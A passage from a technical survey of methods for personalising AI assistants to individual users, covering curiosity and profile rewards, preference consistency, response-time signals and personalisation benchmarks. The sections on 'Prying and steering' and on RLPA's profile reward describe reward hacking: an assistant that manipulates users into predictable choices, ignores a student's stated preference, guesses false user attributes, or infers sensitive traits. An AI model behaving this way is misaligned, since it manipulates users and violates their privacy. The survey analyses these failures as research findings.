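|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Short | 66% | 3% | 0.20 |

The average entropy afterwards is 0.47 bits, so the question has an expected information gain of 0.25 bits. If she chooses the detailed answer, the assistant is less certain than before. Her choice is still useful, because the assistant's earlier confidence that she was a "short" user was misplaced.

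Handa and colleagues' system, OPEN, divides the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. For news recommendation, GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The program uses the ranking to set its initial estimates of how much the reader cares about each feature. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain from 990 possible questions, each of which compares two imaginary articles with two features apiece. GPT-4 puts this question into ordinary language with two sample articles, and the program updates its estimates from the reader's choice.

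The researchers tested OPEN and several alternatives, each on about 40 people. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more, or sooner, than those based on questions GPT-4 came up with alone. GPT-4 made worse predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions than the Bayesian program did, much as the untrained models in the flight task failed to use what they had seen. Some participants complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive, but answers to open-ended questions improved GPT-4's predictions far more than choices between two options did. OPEN's program calculates better than GPT-4 but can't use free-form answers, which are a rich source of evidence.

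### Rewarding the assistant for what it learns

OPEN needs a list of features and a separate program for every subject. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) instead trains the language model itself to find out about users, with a method called CURIO. CURIO builds on ordinary multi-turn RLHF, in which a reward model scores the whole conversation once it is over. That score doesn't show which turns contributed to it, so if a question in the second turn leads to good advice in the tenth, the model has to learn the connection by trial and error. Large groups of users also dominate the average reward, so the model may never explore what other users want.

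CURIO adds a reward at every turn. A second language model, the user model, reads the conversation so far and outputs a belief b, meaning a probability for each type of user. During training the users are simulated, so the researchers know each one's true type, u. In one version, leaving out the usual discounting of later rewards, the total is:

reward = R(conversation, u) + sum, over turns t, of [log b_t(u) − log b_{t−1}(u)]

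R is the usual reward at the end, and the bracket is the curiosity reward. The curiosity reward is positive when a turn raises the probability that the user model assigns to the user's true type. If a "detailed" user's choice raises that probability from 20% to 53%, the reward is 1.4 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If she picks the short answer and the probability falls to 3%, the reward is −2.7 bits. Averaged over both types of user and all their possible choices, the curiosity reward for this question is 0.25 bits, which equals its expected information gain. Training with this reward therefore encourages the assistant to ask the questions OPEN would choose, without having to calculate expected information gain during the conversation.

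Taking differences between turns also prevents the assistant from earning more by losing track of the user and finding out again, because the beliefs in the middle of the conversation cancel when the differences are added up. According to a theorem on potential-based reward shaping, rewards of this form don't change which behaviour is best overall, provided the belief term takes a fixed value at the end of the conversation, so that the differences always add up to the same total. Under that condition, the curiosity reward only makes good behaviour easier to find.

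In the researchers' fitness task, an assistant acting as a health adviser talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends one exercise strategy. The recommendation succeeds if it matches the strategy assigned to that user's profile. The starting model succeeded 54% of the time, ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%. The model trained with ordinary RLHF also did noticeably worse with new users than with those in training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, and that CURIO had learned to ask questions that distinguish users.

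This task suits the method because it consists almost entirely of finding out the user's type. In a second, less favourable task, the assistant taught a topic to simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. Gemini then compared pairs of conversations. Every curiosity reward based on the student's true type made teaching significantly more personalised. Some of these rewards lowered the general quality of the conversation, though those based on differences between turns lowered it less. Gemini rated only the version in the formula above as significantly better in quality than ordinary RLHF.

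### Rewarding an accurate profile

CURIO's user types are coarse, and its belief sits in a separate model. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, have the assistant write down a profile of the user at every turn, as a list of attributes and values, along with its response. Their method, RLPA, rewards the two separately:

reward at turn t = profile reward + response reward

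The profile reward compares the written profile with the simulated user's true one:

profile reward = 2 × (number of correct entries) / (entries written + entries in the true profile)

If a user has four true attributes and the assistant writes three entries, two of them correct, the assistant scores 4/7, or 0.57. The formula penalizes both omissions and mistakes. For the response reward, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer suits the inferred profile. The answer must also be natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and the reward is zero if it fails any of these five tests.

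The profile reward favours guessing. Adding an entry raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. In the example above, a fourth entry is worth adding if its chance of being correct is above 29%. Early in a conversation, when the score is close to zero, almost any guess is worth adding. RLPA can therefore teach a model to write down things about a user that are probably false, and the response reward then encourages it to act on them.

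Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini also playing the users and revealing their attributes gradually. These are the average alignment scores out of 100 over ten turns, for new users with familiar kinds of attribute and with kinds that were absent from training:

| Model | Familiar kinds of attribute | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 8.0 | 1.8 |
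| Trained on example answers | 44.3 | 24.4 |
| Trained with DPO | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Trained with RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to criticise its own answers | 74.6 | 54.7 |

RLPA brought a small model almost level with GPT-4o, although the paper's abstract suggests that the model surpassed it. On the new kinds of attribute, the RLPA model's scores kept rising through all ten turns, while those of the models trained on fixed examples or with DPO peaked around the fifth turn and then fell.

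It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning about the user. With familiar attributes, the RLPA model scored 62 on the first turn, when the user had sent only one message, and 80 on the tenth. It therefore had most of its lead over the untrained model while it still knew little about the user. Training with only the response reward gave an average of 66, compared with 46 for the profile reward alone and 73 for both. Most of the gain came from learning to write suitable answers, and the explicit profile added about seven points.

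The method did well when Zhao and colleagues switched the user's profile at the sixth turn. The RLPA model's score was 70 on that turn and reached 82 by the ninth, while the DPO model's fell from 72 to 26 and recovered only a little. In a separate 70-turn conversation with a fixed profile, the profile score rose from 9 to 53 by the 50th turn and then levelled off, close to the limit set by what the user had revealed. If a user never mentions something, this kind of assistant can infer little about it unless it asks.

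### What a question costs

Neither method penalizes the assistant for taking up the user's time. In Handa and colleagues' study, participants found OPEN's questions no more mentally demanding than the alternatives, but they had agreed to spend five minutes answering questions and wanted nothing else from the conversation. Someone who wants a quick answer about a train may feel differently, and people vary in whether they want to be asked questions at all.

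Expected information gain doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. With the utilities from the earlier example (0.1 for a short answer to a "short" user, 1 for a detailed answer to a "detailed" one), giving everyone the detailed answer yields an average utility of 0.20, while asking first and following the user's choice yields about 0.244. Asking therefore adds about 0.044, on average, to each later answer that uses the result. If the interruption lowers the user's utility by 0.1, as much as a short answer adds for a "short" user, the assistant should ask only if it expects to use the result at least three times.

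Now suppose the detailed answer is worth only 0.05 to users who want it. The question still yields 0.25 bits, but the user's reply can't change what the assistant should do. Even if she picks the detailed answer, the short one has the higher expected value, because there is a 47% chance that she is a "short" user, who values the short answer twice as much as a "detailed" user values the detailed one. Asking therefore wastes her time, but a reward for information alone would still encourage it. In CURIO, the final reward can correct this only if it reflects the user's annoyance, which a simulated user may not express.

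### Prying and steering

If a user's health or political views help to predict what she wants, rewarding a model for learning about her also rewards it for finding these out. Zhao and colleagues warn that their kind of user modelling may infer such attributes without explicit consent, and that others could use them for manipulation or surveillance. RLPA rewards every correct entry in the profile, whether or not the conversation calls for that information. CURIO's potential-based rewards are safer in theory because they don't change which behaviour is best, but this doesn't guarantee that training finds that behaviour. Developers could leave sensitive attributes out of the profile or penalize the model for asking about them, though the penalty wouldn't stop it from inferring the same facts from other things the user says.

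An assistant can also make a user's values easier to infer by changing what she says. Wan and colleagues saw this when they rewarded an assistant for reducing the entropy of its belief about a student's type, without checking that belief against the true type. The assistant did very well with one type of student and badly with the other, insisting on hands-on teaching even after a student had asked for stories. The researchers call this "controlling behavior".

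In the running example, suppose the assistant talks every user into choosing the short answer, and the user model treats that choice as the user's own preference. Entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.20 bits, so an entropy reward gives the assistant about 0.5 bits for every user. A reward based on the user's true type gives it 0.3 bits for each "short" user but subtracts 2.7 for each "detailed" one. Since a fifth of users are "detailed", the assistant loses 0.3 bits on average and does better by letting users choose for themselves.

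The problem can also occur without the curiosity reward. When the final reward did not depend on the individual student, ordinary RLHF also drifted into a single teaching style, a "role-playing video" that no student had asked for but that the reward model scored highly. Rewarding accuracy about the user is a better safeguard than removing the curiosity reward.

For this safeguard, Wan and colleagues assume that a user's type stays fixed throughout the conversation. If a student tries a hands-on lesson and comes to prefer it, the assistant's updated belief about the student would count as a mistake. The method also requires the user's true type, which developers know only because they wrote the simulated user's description. With real people, the nearest substitute is to check whether the assistant's belief predicts their later choices, but the assistant can influence those choices too.

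## How much a few choices can reveal

Every adaptive method assumes that a user's past choices reflect something that will also affect her next one. Suppose users choose the short answer in 80% of an assistant's comparisons, and the developers didn't record who made each choice. Perhaps 80% of users always want short answers and 20% always want detailed ones, or perhaps every user picks the short answer 80% of the time. Adapting to individuals would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second, but the developers couldn't tell the two cases apart from this data.

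### Telling disagreement from noise

The developers can find out by asking each person two equivalent questions. In the divided population, everyone makes the same choice both times. In the uniform one, a person picks the short answer twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the detailed answer twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the two choices match 68% of the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what anonymous choices leave open. They also allow for people who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. In all three of these populations, short answers win 80% of comparisons:

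| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% always want short answers, 20% always want detailed ones | 32% | 0% |
| Everyone picks the short answer 80% of the time | 32% | 32% |
| 60% always want short answers, 40% have no preference | 32% | 20% |

Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in how strongly they lean towards one answer. They proved that repeated questions reveal it:

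τ = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person gives two different answers)

This gives 0.64 for the first row of the table, 0 for the second and 0.24 for the third. If we only have anonymous choices, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64, and 0% to 40% of the choices could be random picks by people with no preference. If each InstructGPT contractor would have contradicted themselves as often as two contractors disagreed (about 27% of the time), the contractors had no lasting disagreement for a personalised model to learn.

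Repeated questions still can't separate inconsistency from indifference. If everybody had no preference 40% of the time and wanted a short answer the rest of the time, the results would match the second row. A "no preference" button measures indifference directly, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that developers need both the button and the repeats to recover all three quantities. The distinction matters because developers should adapt to users who really disagree, average out noise, and ask further questions or hold back where people have no clear preference.

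Developers need only a moderate amount of extra data if they repeat just a sample of their questions. The researchers' formula requires about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate of τ within 0.1 for one question. These numbers are conservative. In the researchers' simulations, 512 single answers, with at most 64 repeats and 64 answers that allowed "no preference", were enough to choose reliably among the three responses.

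These results assume that a person's two answers are independent, given their tastes. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. A high τ can also come from differences in how people interpret the question, for example if some always take "helpful" to mean informative and others always take it to mean reassuring.

### How consistent people are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of the preferences they had first described as "much better" and 59% of those they had described as "slightly better", but a gap this size could easily be chance in so small a sample.

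This agreement rate limits how well any model can predict such choices. Someone who picks their usual favourite with probability p agrees with themselves p² + (1 − p)² of the time, so 68% agreement corresponds to a p of 0.8. Even a model that perfectly captured these people's tastes would predict at most about 80% of their choices correctly. The limit would be somewhat higher if some participants switched to or from "about the same", which they could also choose. The study can't show how much the participants differed from one another, because each judged answers to their own questions.

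In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings record preferences people never had. They looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same PRISM participant had scored. In a fifth of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

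The researchers classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might look balanced one day and evasive another. Inattention could explain some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

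An adaptive model can become very confident about a user who has no preference. Suppose such a user makes ten choices in the running example and picks each kind of answer five times. Each short choice shifts the odds more than each detailed one, so the model ends up assigning a 99% probability to her being a "short" user. Her choices fit neither type well, but the model allows for only those two types.

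Many people say they have no preference when researchers give them that option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants rated the two answers about the same in 148 of 821 judgements. Many developers discard such ties, and so lose the clearest sign that a user has no preference for the model to adapt to.

### How many users a few choices can distinguish

The number of choices limits how much they can reveal about a user, even if the choices are perfectly consistent. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so N choices produce at most 2^N different records. Singh and colleagues describe the choices in FSPO's prompt as an N-bit description of the user. Eight choices can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user, so separately identifying all 1,500 simulated users in FSPO's general-question dataset would take at least 11 choices.

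Eight choices usually distinguish fewer than 256 kinds of user because the questions overlap. Suppose users differ only in how they weigh length against formality. Their possible weights form a plane, and each comparison corresponds to a line through the origin that separates users who prefer the first answer from users who prefer the second. Eight such lines divide the plane into at most 16 regions, so eight choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. If the answers in every comparison differ only in length, the eight choices distinguish only two kinds.

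*One for All* (Canal, Mason et al., 2022) studies a related model in which each user has an ideal point in a space of k features and prefers items closer to it. The paper proves that finding this point takes at least k non-redundant comparisons from the user, even if the user could report exactly how much closer one item is than the other.

The result also shows why it helps to learn from other people. The system has to learn how users perceive distance, which takes another k(k + 1)/2 numbers. With ten features, a single user would have to supply 65 comparisons to determine everything. If 1,000 users perceive distance in the same way, they can share the comparisons needed to learn it, and each needs to supply only slightly more than ten on average. Real systems need more comparisons because yes-or-no answers contain less information than exact distances.

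Noise lowers the limit further. If a choice matches the user's preference 80% of the time, it carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1. Eight such choices carry at most 2.2 bits, about enough to tell four kinds of user apart. Identifying one user among 1,500 would take at least 38 choices.

A model can make good predictions without identifying the user exactly. In the flight-booking task, five choices among three flights each can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different sequences, too few to distinguish all 624 simulated users. The Bayesian Assistant still usually picked the right flight, because many users with different preference weights want the same one.

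### A theorem about adapting from choices alone

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove a more serious limitation in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. When a transformer reads a new user's choices in its prompt and predicts the next one, its predictions can stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

In their setup, each user has a list of weights w on a fixed set of features, and the Bradley–Terry model describes the user's choices. Each comparison enters the prompt as a list d of the differences between the two answers' features, plus a label z, which is 1 or −1 depending on the choice. The transformer has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. It makes its prediction in two steps:

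s = average of z × d over the user's comparisons

predicted chance of choosing the second answer = σ(s · U · d_new)

U is a table of numbers learned once, during training, and used for every user. The model can predict every choice correctly only if multiplying the summary s by U recovers the user's weights w. Sun and colleagues proved that training reliably finds the best available U, so any remaining error doesn't come from poor training or too little data.

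The difficulty is that s doesn't grow in proportion to w. The proof uses a single feature, on which the two answers always differ by 1 in one direction or the other. With enough examples, s approaches tanh(w/2), which flattens out as w increases. U is then a single multiplier, and for the training population in the proof its best value comes to about 2.6. The table shows what this does to four new users:

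| User's weight w | How often the user picks her favourite | Summary s | Multiplier she needs | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 2.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.6 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 4.1 | 92% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 6.0 | 93% |

No single multiplier suits all four. In this example the model gets only the probabilities wrong and still predicts the right answer every time, but with more features it can also predict the wrong answer. Suppose the user's comparisons each differ by 1 in either detail or formality, and her weights are 4 for detail and 1 for formality. The summaries the model receives are in the ratio 0.96 to 0.46, so it infers that she values detail about twice as much as formality, when she values it four times as much. She would prefer a later answer with one more unit of detail and three fewer of formality than the alternative, but the model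 predicts that she won't.

### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

Sun and colleagues describe adapting to unseen users from binary choices as "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". Their proof doesn't support this. It shows that multiplying s by a fixed table can't recover w, not that s lacks the necessary information. In the one-feature example, a simple formula recovers the weight exactly:

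w = ln[(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

The same is true with many features. With unlimited examples, s is the gradient (the list of slopes) of the function

F(w) = average over comparisons of 2 ln cosh(w · d / 2)

If the comparisons vary along every feature, F curves upwards in every direction (it is strictly convex), so its gradient is never the same at two different points. This means that two users with different weights always produce different summaries, and a model that can apply a nonlinear transformation to s could in principle recover any user's weights.

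Logistic regression, which PReF uses to fit a new user's weights, already does this when its assumptions hold and the user supplies enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier constructions in which transformers carry out gradient descent, a step-by-step procedure that can fit such a regression. The theorem therefore describes a limit of one-layer linear attention and does not establish what the far larger models behind today's assistants can do.

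When examples are few, though, consistent choices reveal little about how strong a preference is. This problem makes VPL's reward scales unreliable, and every method faces it. Extra evidence about preference strength could help.

### Adding response time

Sun and colleagues propose using the time people take to choose. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, at a rate set by the difference in reward between two options until it reaches one of two thresholds. In this model, strong preferences lead to faster and more consistent choices. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had already combined choices and response times to estimate users' weights.

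If g is the difference in reward and the thresholds are at ½ and −½, the model gives:

average choice = tanh(g/2)

average time = tanh(g/2) / (2g)

average choice ÷ average time = 2g

Dividing one average by the other removes the tanh and leaves a quantity proportional to the difference in reward. Decision time remains informative even when choices have almost stopped changing. Increasing g from 4 to 6 raises the favourite's share of choices only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it shortens the average decision by 31%. If the transformer's summary uses the ratio of the two averages instead of z, one fixed table U works for every user, including users unlike any in training.

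The researchers tested this with simulated users whose choices and times came from the same drift-diffusion model. The new users' weights came from a different distribution from those of the training users. The table shows accuracy for the linear-attention model and for GPT-2:

| Information in the prompt | Linear attention, familiar kinds of user | Linear attention, new kinds | GPT-2, familiar kinds | GPT-2, new kinds |
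|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy on new kinds of user but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. One likely reason is that the choices-only model adjusts U to suit the training population, which helps with similar users but hurts with different ones. With response times, the ideal U depends only on the features. GPT-2's poor result on new kinds of user with choices alone doesn't support the impossibility claim, because its training included no such users and so didn't teach it to interpret their choices. The versions with and without response times also used different training losses, so response times may not explain the whole difference.

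For a test on real people, Sun and colleagues used data from a 2018 experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of options. Each option contained two foods, one of which the participant would receive at random. After 16 example choices, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on held-out participants from 63.1% to 70.5%. After four choices, it raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

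That is encouraging, but the model also received each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it only had to learn how people combine two known ratings. An assistant doesn't have a user's ratings of its possible answers.

The theory also requires more data than one user can normally provide. It averages the choices and response times of K people who share the same weights and answer the same question, then divides one average by the other. The error bound includes a term that shrinks as K grows but not as the number of questions grows, so the guarantee doesn't cover one person who answers each question once. To group a new user with people who share her weights, the developers would also need to know roughly what those weights are, which is what they are trying to find out.

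### What response time would measure in a chat

People can compare two snacks at a glance, but comparing two answers takes longer because they have to read both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. They presumably spent most of that time reading and understanding the responses.

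*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the time people take to choose between two texts carries useful information about their preferences. The method trains a reward model to put a larger reward gap between two texts when people chose between them faster. It compares times only between choices made by the same annotator on texts of similar length. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary reward model.

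The benefit disappeared with real annotators' response times, taken from a dataset called MultiPref. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the ordinary model scored 52.6%, the version with response times 47.2%, and a version that ranked comparisons at random 47.7%. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, the score rose to 55.6%, so the method can work with a better signal. Response time correlated at 0.47 with text length and at most −0.08 with annotator agreement. MultiPref's annotators also had to explain and categorise their choices, which lengthened the recorded times, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task might give better results.

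In an ordinary chat, the user usually sees one answer and makes no explicit choice. The time before her next message includes reading, thinking, typing and anything else she does. The drift-diffusion formula would treat much of this time as hesitation. A "detailed" user who spends five minutes reading a long answer she likes would seem to have a weaker preference than someone who skims a short one and moves on. If a user takes twice as long over everything, the formula halves her estimated preferences, although comparing her times only with each other would correct for that.

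*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training loss that isn't biased by small errors in the model of response times. This helps if people spend most of the recorded time deciding, but not if they spend most of it reading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably and suggest looking for other signals.

The simplest alternative is to ask people how strong their preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried this, using annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear". The resulting reward model scored 53.2% on RewardBench 2, 0.6 points above the ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance.

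## Testing on people the model was not trained on

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a model that read only users' choices did much worse with new kinds of user than with familiar ones. A personalised model's score therefore means little unless we know how similar the test users are to those in the training data.

### Known, new and unfamiliar users

The easiest test is to train a model on some of each person's choices and have it predict the rest. This test suits P-DPO, which stores a vector for each person, but it can't show how an assistant will treat a new user.

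To test a model on new users similar to those it was trained on, researchers hold out some of the people in a dataset, usually at random. The held-out users joined the same study and did the same tasks as the training users. Cai and colleagues, for example, held out half of PRISM's participants.

A test on users unlike those in training needs people from a different source, such as a country or website that contributed no training data. FSPO's human study comes close, because FSPO was trained only on simulated users.

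A model makes its largest errors on unfamiliar users when it has seen only a few of their choices. Suppose the model in the running example has learned that 20% of users are "detailed", and is then used at a research institute where 80% are. After one detailed choice, it gives a 53% probability that the user is "detailed", when the correct figure is 95%. After one short choice, it gives 3% instead of 33%. After three detailed choices, it gives 96%, close to the correct 99.7%, because the evidence now outweighs the starting assumption. Splitting users at random can't reveal this error, because the training and test groups then have roughly the same mix of people.

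### Splitting by person and by conversation

Researchers should first divide the people into training, validation and test users. They use data from training users to set the model's weights and data from validation users to choose between settings or prompts, and they don't use data from test users until the end. If researchers divide the comparisons at random instead, most people end up in both the training and test sets, and the test measures only how well the model predicts new choices by users it was trained on.

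Each test user's choices also need to be split into the support set and the choices the model must predict. Each conversation has to go entirely into one or the other, because removing exact duplicates still leaves comparisons that overlap. PRISM's comparisons overlap because participants rated up to four responses to the same opening prompt. If the support set shows that someone rated A above B and B above C, a model can infer that they rated A above C without learning anything about their taste.

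The support set should also come from conversations that took place before the test choices, because a real assistant can't learn from conversations that haven't happened yet. Written profiles should be based only on those earlier conversations too, since a summary of someone's full history may already contain the answer to the test question.

### PersonalRewardBench and its filters

Ryan and colleagues split their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, by person and then by time. The test users are 89 of the 131 Chatbot Arena users and 378 of the 723 PRISM users. The model must use the first 70% of each test user's conversations as evidence to predict that user's choices in the last 30%.

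Three filters reduced 33,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons by 13,383 people to a benchmark of 1,338 comparisons by 131 people. The first removed anyone with fewer than five comparisons. The second removed requests where GPT-4o-mini judged that reasonable people could not disagree about the better answer, such as sorting a list of numbers. The third removed pairs of answers that five language models all judged the same way.

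The benchmark therefore consists of choices that frequent raters made on questions of taste, between answers that AI judges disagreed about. These choices are a sensible place to look for individual differences, but they overstate how much those differences matter in ordinary use. The last filter was also meant to remove careless or mischievous choices, such as picking a nonsensical answer. But a person with unusual tastes could sincerely disagree with all five judges, and the filter would then remove the comparisons that show how their tastes differ. Pairs that divide the judges may also include many near-ties, on which people tend to choose inconsistently.

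The table shows accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, told nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |
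| P-GenRM | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The pooled reward model beat all three of the older personalised methods by at least six points. Adding personas and examples to it changed accuracy by less than the margin of error, about 5.5 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.7 for PRISM. Only P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues tested later, clearly beat pooled training.

Two features of the design complicate these comparisons. The pooled model was trained on the unfiltered datasets, which include the test users' earlier choices, so it wasn't being tested on new people. Ryan and colleagues also used Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini to help filter the data before testing the two models as judges. Removing the pairs that were easy for these models lowers their scores.

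The two datasets also differ in how much extra evidence helps. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, each additional choice from a Chatbot Arena user raised accuracy by about 0.8 points. PRISM showed no such trend, possibly because its participants had only five or six conversations each. Extra choices often came from the same conversation, and these may reveal less about a person than choices about different topics.

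### A benchmark without users' choices

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but uses a different approach. It builds on LaMP-QA, a collection of people's questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the person's earlier questions and a list of points an answer should cover to satisfy them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. The benchmark has 2,830 of these pairs, one per user, and tests whether a model prefers the answer that covers the points.

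The highest score in any subject is 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash without any information about the user. It scored 98% to 99% when Ma and colleagues gave it the list of points. The difference suggests how much a model could gain by working out what each person wants.

General models score well above 50% partly because personal wishes overlap with good advice. One person's list included communicating with a supervisor, which many advisers would recommend to anyone. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general, with annotators rating their helpfulness at 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the preferred answer up to 65% of the time. That is far enough above chance to account for part of the scores, although Ma and colleagues take it as evidence against stylistic shortcuts.

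Adding a person's earlier questions directly to the prompt generally made standard reward models less accurate. Results improved when a separate model first turned the history into a list of points the person would probably want. Among reward models fine-tuned on Chatbot Arena data, a profile helped an 8-billion-parameter model in 12 of 15 comparisons but hurt a 3-billion-parameter model in 10 of 15.

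Ma and colleagues also checked whether a high benchmark score predicts better answers. They used six reward models to choose among a small language model's answers and to train it. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark had correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with their rankings in these two uses. Both correlations are higher than PersonalRewardBench's, but with six models they could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both uses.

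PersonalRewardBench contains real choices, but few from each person. Personalized RewardBench has cleaner labels, but no user chose between its answers, so it can't show whether a model learns from choices.

### Learning a shared prompt

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether meta-learning works when the model's weights stay fixed and only the wording of a prompt can change. The model follows the prompt to turn a person's history into a short profile, then reads that profile before answering a question about the person.

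The researchers wrote an initial prompt, and the model repeatedly revised it using cases from 40 training users where its profiles had led to wrong answers. The researchers kept the version that worked best for 30 validation users, then tested it on 200 new people in each of two tasks. The tasks were to predict which of 15 categories a person would assign to a news article and what rating from 1 to 5 they would give a product.

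| What the model read | Correct news categories | Average error in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other person | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Profile from the original prompt | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Profile from the optimised prompt | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Profile from a prompt optimised on the wrong people's histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant examples from the person's history | 79.0% | 0.250 |

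The optimised prompt did slightly worse than the original on both tasks, though the differences could be chance. In the control in the fifth row, the researchers replaced each training user's history with somebody else's but still scored the learner on that user's own answers. At test time it received the right histories. If ordinary training had made the prompt better at adapting to people, training with the wrong histories should have produced a much worse prompt. But the two prompts performed about equally well.

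Byrne and colleagues conclude that the score they were optimising did not reflect whether a history belonged to the right person. On the 30 validation users, swapping histories lowered news accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5-point gain to an 11.7-point loss. Among the 200 test users, the wrong person's profile scored about 10 points lower than the right one. So the right history does help, and 30 people were probably too few to show it reliably.

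The chosen prompt scored 84.6% on the news task with the 30 validation users and 76.5% with test users. Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions, but choosing the best of many prompts on so few people also favours prompts that do well by chance. Without a separate test group, the researchers would have reported the higher figure.

This result doesn't refute methods that train weights, such as FSPO and Meta Reward Modeling. Training weights can change how the model uses a person's choices, whereas rewording a prompt can only draw on skills the model already has. The original prompt also already included an instruction to produce a sensible profile. Byrne and colleagues used only one model, 40 training users and two tasks with fixed answers, and they leave gradient-based training for future work. But their controls apply equally to weight-trained methods.

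### PRISM participants return after two years

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to the people who had supplied PRISM's data in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 participants, from 52 countries, compared four models:

- **Individual fine-tuning:** Llama 3.1 8B trained with P-DPO on PRISM, using the participant's own stored vector.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model trained with ordinary DPO on everybody's PRISM choices.
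- **Prompting:** an untuned Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt contained either the participant's demographic details or those details plus a GPT-4o summary of their preferences.
- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.

Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message, saw the four models' responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they did not have to pay it. The models had anonymous labels and appeared in random order.

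| Model | Favourite first response | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

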